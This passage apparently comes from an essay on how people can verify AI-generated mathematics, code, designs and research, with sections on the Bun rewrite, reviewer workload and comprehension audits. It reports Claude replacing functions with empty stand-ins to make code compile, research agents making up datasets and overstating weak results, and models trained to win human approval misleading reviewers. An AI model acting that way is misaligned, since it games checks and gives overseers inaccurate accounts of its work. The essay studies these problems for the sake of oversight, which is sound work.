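Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

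Those failures would help readers judge the results that have no Lean proof. Suppose the model correctly solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. If human reviewers approve every correct proof and only 1 percent of the wrong ones, about 36 of the approved proofs will be wrong, nearly a tenth of the total. If the model instead usually reported that it had no proof, reviewers would approve far fewer wrong ones. Readers need to know which case is closer to the truth, and they cannot learn this from the 722 manuscripts alone.

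Indirect evidence also conflicted. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the panel confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says it has not endorsed them. The panel had advised companies to disclose their prompts, but OpenAI did not.

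Some manuscripts are also hard to understand. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on a favorite problem. In pure mathematics, a correct theorem that nobody understands is frustrating but does little harm. But anyone who wants to act on a theorem has to know its assumptions and whether the real world satisfies them. If an AI system proves that its schedule for a power grid never overloads a line, the proof will assume a capacity for each line, and an engineer still has to find out whether an old line can carry that much. For many plans, such as a new way to treat a city's water, there is no useful theorem to prove.

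### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Developers usually test large programs rather than prove them correct. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how tests were used to check code that an AI system wrote. Bun runs and builds JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common mistakes in handling memory.

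In May 2026 an engineer, Sumner, had a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude translate the code. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and he supervised them alone. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's published prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

The translation added roughly a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code but could not base his decision on reading all of it. Instead, he had two other copies of Claude review each piece of code. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. It had compiled without errors and looked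 plausible.

Bun's tests also did not depend on the language the program was written in, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one operating system, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner accepted the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were really running, which was a sensible precaution because Claude had replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins when he earlier asked for code that compiled.

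### What the tests missed

Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all of which Sumner says his team has fixed. One came from a kind of check that looks the same in both languages. Zig runs the check in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that goes to users. Claude translated one of these checks faithfully, including a necessary operation inside it, so the feature worked in the developers' version but failed for some users. In another case, Claude left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently none of the tests exceeded the new limit, though some real projects did.

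Nineteen known faults in a million lines is a good result, especially as Sumner counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. However, Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and his count of faults includes only those that somebody noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence on his own computer that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already contained the Rust version. This confirms that the company relies on the new code, but is much weaker evidence that the code is sound. After the port, the team also began testing the parts of Bun that read files and other text with automatically generated inputs, which had led to about 15 further corrections after 100 billion runs.

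Bun was also unusually easy to test. The old program gave the right answer in almost any situation, so the testers did not have to decide what the new one should do. For a new design, someone has to decide this for every test, and will probably miss situations that nobody has foreseen. Sumner's team could also fix a fault by releasing a new version. A fault in a bridge or a drug may harm people before anyone can fix it, and no practical amount of testing can rule out very rare failures.

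### A readable rule and an unreadable chip

Tests are more informative when engineers can also read what they are testing. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has language models propose programs, scores the programs automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025 Google disclosed that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in its data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Google chose the rule over a neural network partly because it is short, ordinary code, so engineers can understand it, correct it and predict what it will do.

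The rule compares the processing power and memory a job needs with what each machine has free, so an engineer can work out on paper how it would treat a job that needs a lot of memory and almost no processing. If the rule were a neural network, the engineer could only test such jobs and observe the results. Reading the code does not fully explain why this rule beats others, but a user who wants to avoid a disaster mainly needs to know where it could fail.

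In work published at the end of 2024, engineers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used AI to design parts of chips for wireless communication. Human designers usually combine familiar shapes whose behavior they can calculate, but the AI produced metal patterns that look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the Princeton group, said that people could not really understand these patterns, but that the patterns could work better than conventional ones.

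Engineers can still simulate such a chip, build it and measure how it handles signals. For many of these parts, that is a strong test, because a simple metal structure responds to signals in a regular way. Measurements across its frequency range therefore predict how it will handle other signals in that range. They are less useful for predicting what happens if the chip gets hot, ages or sits next to a different component. The computer-designed oscillator that Bostrom described passed its test only because there were other computers nearby. A designer who understands a shape can often tell which changes in its surroundings will matter, but engineers without that understanding have to guess which conditions to test.

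### Twice the code, less human review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the work of 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before somebody merges them. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

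Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. More pull requests were reviewed automatically by AI instead, with the share rising from about 19 to 84 percent.

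For every 1,000 pull requests in a typical month at the start, there were 3,100 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from about 390 to 650, so people did more real reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 110 to 990.

The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. Developers merged 85 percent of pull requests, down from 91 percent, and the share that reversed a previous change fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence, because it partly reflects how strict reviewers are, and many reviews had become automatic or silent. Reversals are more informative, since a lot of obviously broken code would have forced developers to undo more changes. He and his colleagues also found that after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the codebase than to add a new feature there.

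They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they cannot rule out hidden harm. A developer reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only when someone has to change it years later. A low reversal rate is therefore evidence about how the code performs in ordinary conditions, as were the four good years at Long-Term Capital Management for its models.

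Studies of open-source software also find little review. Most pull requests that people made with AI help closed without any explicit review, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026). Contributors who did not own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members of the project. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares five AI agents with human developers. On average, projects merged pull requests from all five agents faster than those from humans, although pull requests from four of the agents drew more comments. At the company in He and colleagues' study, however, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to merge after a person first looked at them. The results may differ because developers give some agents simple, well-defined jobs that need little discussion.

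### Reviewers who knew the answer

People can review AI work well if they know the subject and have enough time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference, and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

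The agents had proposed ideas much like those of the original authors but tested them on small datasets, some of which the agents had made up. They then presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers had noticed many of the same problems and never recommended accepting a paper over dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and kept the same approach. The criticism was sound but had little effect, as happened with the doubts S&P's analysts had about the CPDO ratings.

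Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second AI model failed in similar ways on one of the papers, but Kirgis and colleagues still plan to repeat the study with newer models. The reviewers had already spent months on the same question, an advantage that few institutions have. Institutions usually ask an AI system for a plan because nobody on their staff has worked out the answer.

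Reviewers without that advantage may be easier to fool. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The models are now old, and people with more time might have done better, though reviewers whose workload has doubled do not have more time.

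AI can help reviewers, as it did in OpenAI's early experiment with model-written criticisms. But using AI to do the work can leave people less able to check it. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin ran randomized experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults in it, and were not significantly faster on average. Reviewers have to read code and find faults, so AI criticism might help current reviewers while AI-written code leaves the next generation with too little practice. Neither study measured both effects, so it is unclear which is larger.

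Some AI developers no longer read most of what their systems write. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that his colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models.

### Auditing the company or the work

An outside auditor could give decision-makers a second opinion, but most current schemes do not examine individual plans or designs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A hospital considering an AI-made treatment plan would learn something from these arrangements about how the company behind the AI system governs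 itself, but nothing about the plan.

Companies can be certified under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, if an auditor confirms that they have processes for managing AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the standard does not address how well staff understand their work. A stricter proposal by Brundage and others would give auditors deep access for months and let them interview employees about how the company's processes work in practice. The European Union's AI Act addresses understanding more directly. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, but it does not clearly specify how much those people must understand. American bank supervisors have excluded generative AI from their guidance on models.

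Auditing a developer is still worthwhile. A company that hides failed tests is more likely to sell a dangerous product, and an auditor with access to its records may find them. But an airline could not have learned from the FAA's approval of Boeing's certification unit that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack vane.

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* of work inside AI companies. An independent auditor would choose a recent contribution, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, as in the oral examination for a doctorate. They would have to answer without AI help. Between them, they would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they produced it. They would also need a good grasp of the main findings, but would not have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the industry generally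 knows. If they failed, work on the contribution and any release that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for advanced AI that makes continued work depend on evidence that the people responsible understand it. Their proposal would give auditors the power to stop a project, which the FAA's dissenting engineers lacked. But it has not been tried, and it concerns research at AI companies rather than plans that a hospital or a town council might carry out. There is no obvious reason why such an institution could not use the same method. Before acting on an AI-made plan, it could have an outsider question the officials who intend to approve it.

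Comprehension audits would cover only a sample of the work. If auditors examined one contribution in fifty, any given dangerous contribution would have a 98 percent chance of going unexamined. Much of the benefit would have to come from people preparing for an audit that might never happen. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. An institution would do better to examine every plan that could cause irreversible harm.

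People can also understand a design thoroughly and still misuse it, as banks did with the Gaussian copula. An auditor would therefore need to ask what the contributors planned to do about the weaknesses they could describe, and who could overrule them.
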